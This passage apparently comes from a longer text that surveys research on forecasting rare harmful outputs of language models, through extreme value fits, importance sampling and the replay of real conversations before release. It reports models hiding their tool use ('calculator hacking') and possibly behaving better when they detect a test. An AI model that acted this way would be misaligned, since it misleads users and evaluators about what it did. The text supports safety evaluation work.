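Developers can check forecasts more directly for language models, because a popular model receives so many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the change in scale from testing, which might use 1,000 queries, to release, when users might send billions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, assume that both sets of queries come from the same distribution, so R equals 1, and then ask how dangerous the worst query will be.

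A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so each query has its own probability p of producing a harmful output. This probability does the job of a severity score, since it ranks queries even when none of them has yet produced any harm. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach it.
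4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that

−ln p_max(n) = C n^(−k)

where p_max(n) is the forecast for the worst of n queries, and C and k come from the fit. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has shrunk from 6 to 4, and it shrinks by the same third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries, 1 in 60 for 100,000 and 1 in 15 for a million.

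Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on much larger sets. For most of these tests, p was the probability of one specified harmful output, which takes a single run of the model to compute. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, alongside the error of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

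| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the misuse tests that went from 900 queries to 90,000. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is surprisingly large if 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

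The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. An accurate forecast would be too low 63% of the time, because the method predicts the level that one query in n exceeds, and the worst of n queries has a 63% chance of exceeding that level. Jones and colleagues use 50% as the ideal, so their comparison understates how far the method errs towards caution, which is the safer direction.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was closer to what a developer would want to know. They sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 powers of ten, but the probabilities were also higher, which leaves less room for large errors on that scale.

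No test covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to continue to billions of queries, but a line fitted to ten points is little evidence that it will. They also leave changes in the distribution of queries to later work. People who want harmful answers adapt their requests to what the model will answer, and a sample of earlier queries doesn't include those adapted requests.

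### The same question, 10,000 times

In most safety tests, a model answers each question once or a few times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to trick them. They first generated one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

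| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. A developer who tested each request once would not have noticed the difference.

Rare outputs like these become almost certain to occur when a model answers enough queries. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a million queries produce one harmful answer on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%. After ten million queries, that chance is above 99.99%.

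Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 answers to every request. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then reweight them to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers. This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

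Estimates that need less computation made it practical to study how wording affects the risk of failure. Another model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. Phi-4's estimated probability for one request rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of the 25. The higher figure is easy to check by sampling, but the lower one isn't. It may be too low if the altered model missed some of the ways to fail, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, an estimate for one wording is clearly a poor guide to how a model handles the same question from thousands of people, who will phrase it differently.

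Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rephrased requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. The test was easy because the split was random, so almost every request in the second group had a rewording in the first, and because the second group was only 2.3 times as large.

A separate model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes limit how small a probability can be measured. If the judge wrongly flags ten in every million harmless answers, the estimate will settle near ten in a million even for a model whose true rate is one in a million. More samples would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

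Other estimators of rare outputs appeared in 2026, differing mostly in how they steer the sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a copy of the model's parameters until the rare output becomes common, then reweight the samples to correct for the change. They tested more than 300 harmless stand-in events with independently known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the computation spent on training. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and, much as in splitting, copy the partial answers that look most likely to become harmful. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, their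 average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But these harms were common, at 0.25% to 3.8% of answers, and plain random sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by about 7% to 28%. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use Markov chain Monte Carlo, cutting an answer at a random point and regenerating the rest. They applied it to a small story-writing model to estimate how often its stories are very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

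### Replaying real conversations

All these estimators need queries, which a company with a model already in use can take from its own records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2026 for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. After the release, the same grader scored real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome. OpenAI has started to use the method in its safety reviews before release.

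The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Forecast and actual rates generally agreed to within a factor of two to five, and their correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. That high correlation partly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model also gave good forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on the main statistical measure, which averages over all 20.

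The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed. For GPT-5.4, it beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate moved by at least half. Across releases, there were 13 such changes for which OpenAI also had a conventional test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them and the conventional test in 7, which is close to chance. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of input distribution matters more for forecasting than the difficulty of the prompts. Large changes are also the most important to forecast, because a developer gains most from knowing which behaviours are about to get worse.

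The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any remaining error then had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error from the change in users' prompts would have been about 2.5-fold.

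The replay's figure of 2.5 measures how much the change in prompts altered the failure rates that actually occurred. The density-ratio bound can only limit this effect, because R covers the worst possible arrangement of failures. The 2.5 applies to one company's chat users between two successive models. A release that lets people do something new could change the prompts much more.

A second experiment found that conventional safety tests resemble real use much less than replayed conversations do. A detector model classified complete conversations as tests or real use. It flagged as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional evaluations. These figures give a lower bound on R. About 94.6% of real conversations pass as real, compared with at most 1.1% of conventional ones, so some conversations must be at least 85 times as likely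 in use as in the tests. The model under test may also detect the difference and behave better in tests. The same calculation for replayed conversations gives a lower bound of only 1.05, but a detector cannot show that R is small, because it may miss differences that matter.

Models that act through tools are harder to replay, since a command to edit a file has no effect unless the file exists. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original records and a copy of the code. A judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulating model didn't have the records and code, the figure was 11.6%.

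Outside researchers can try the same approach with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers held with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is a surprisingly small increase for conversations more than a year old, but both datasets came from ChatGPT users, so the result may not carry over to other companies' models.

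Replaying conversations is still random testing, so it can easily miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Replaying one million would probably miss it. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, even if a million tested replies contained no failures, the 3/n limit would still allow 7,500 failures a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for the bias afterwards, as in importance sampling, but they have not yet tried it.
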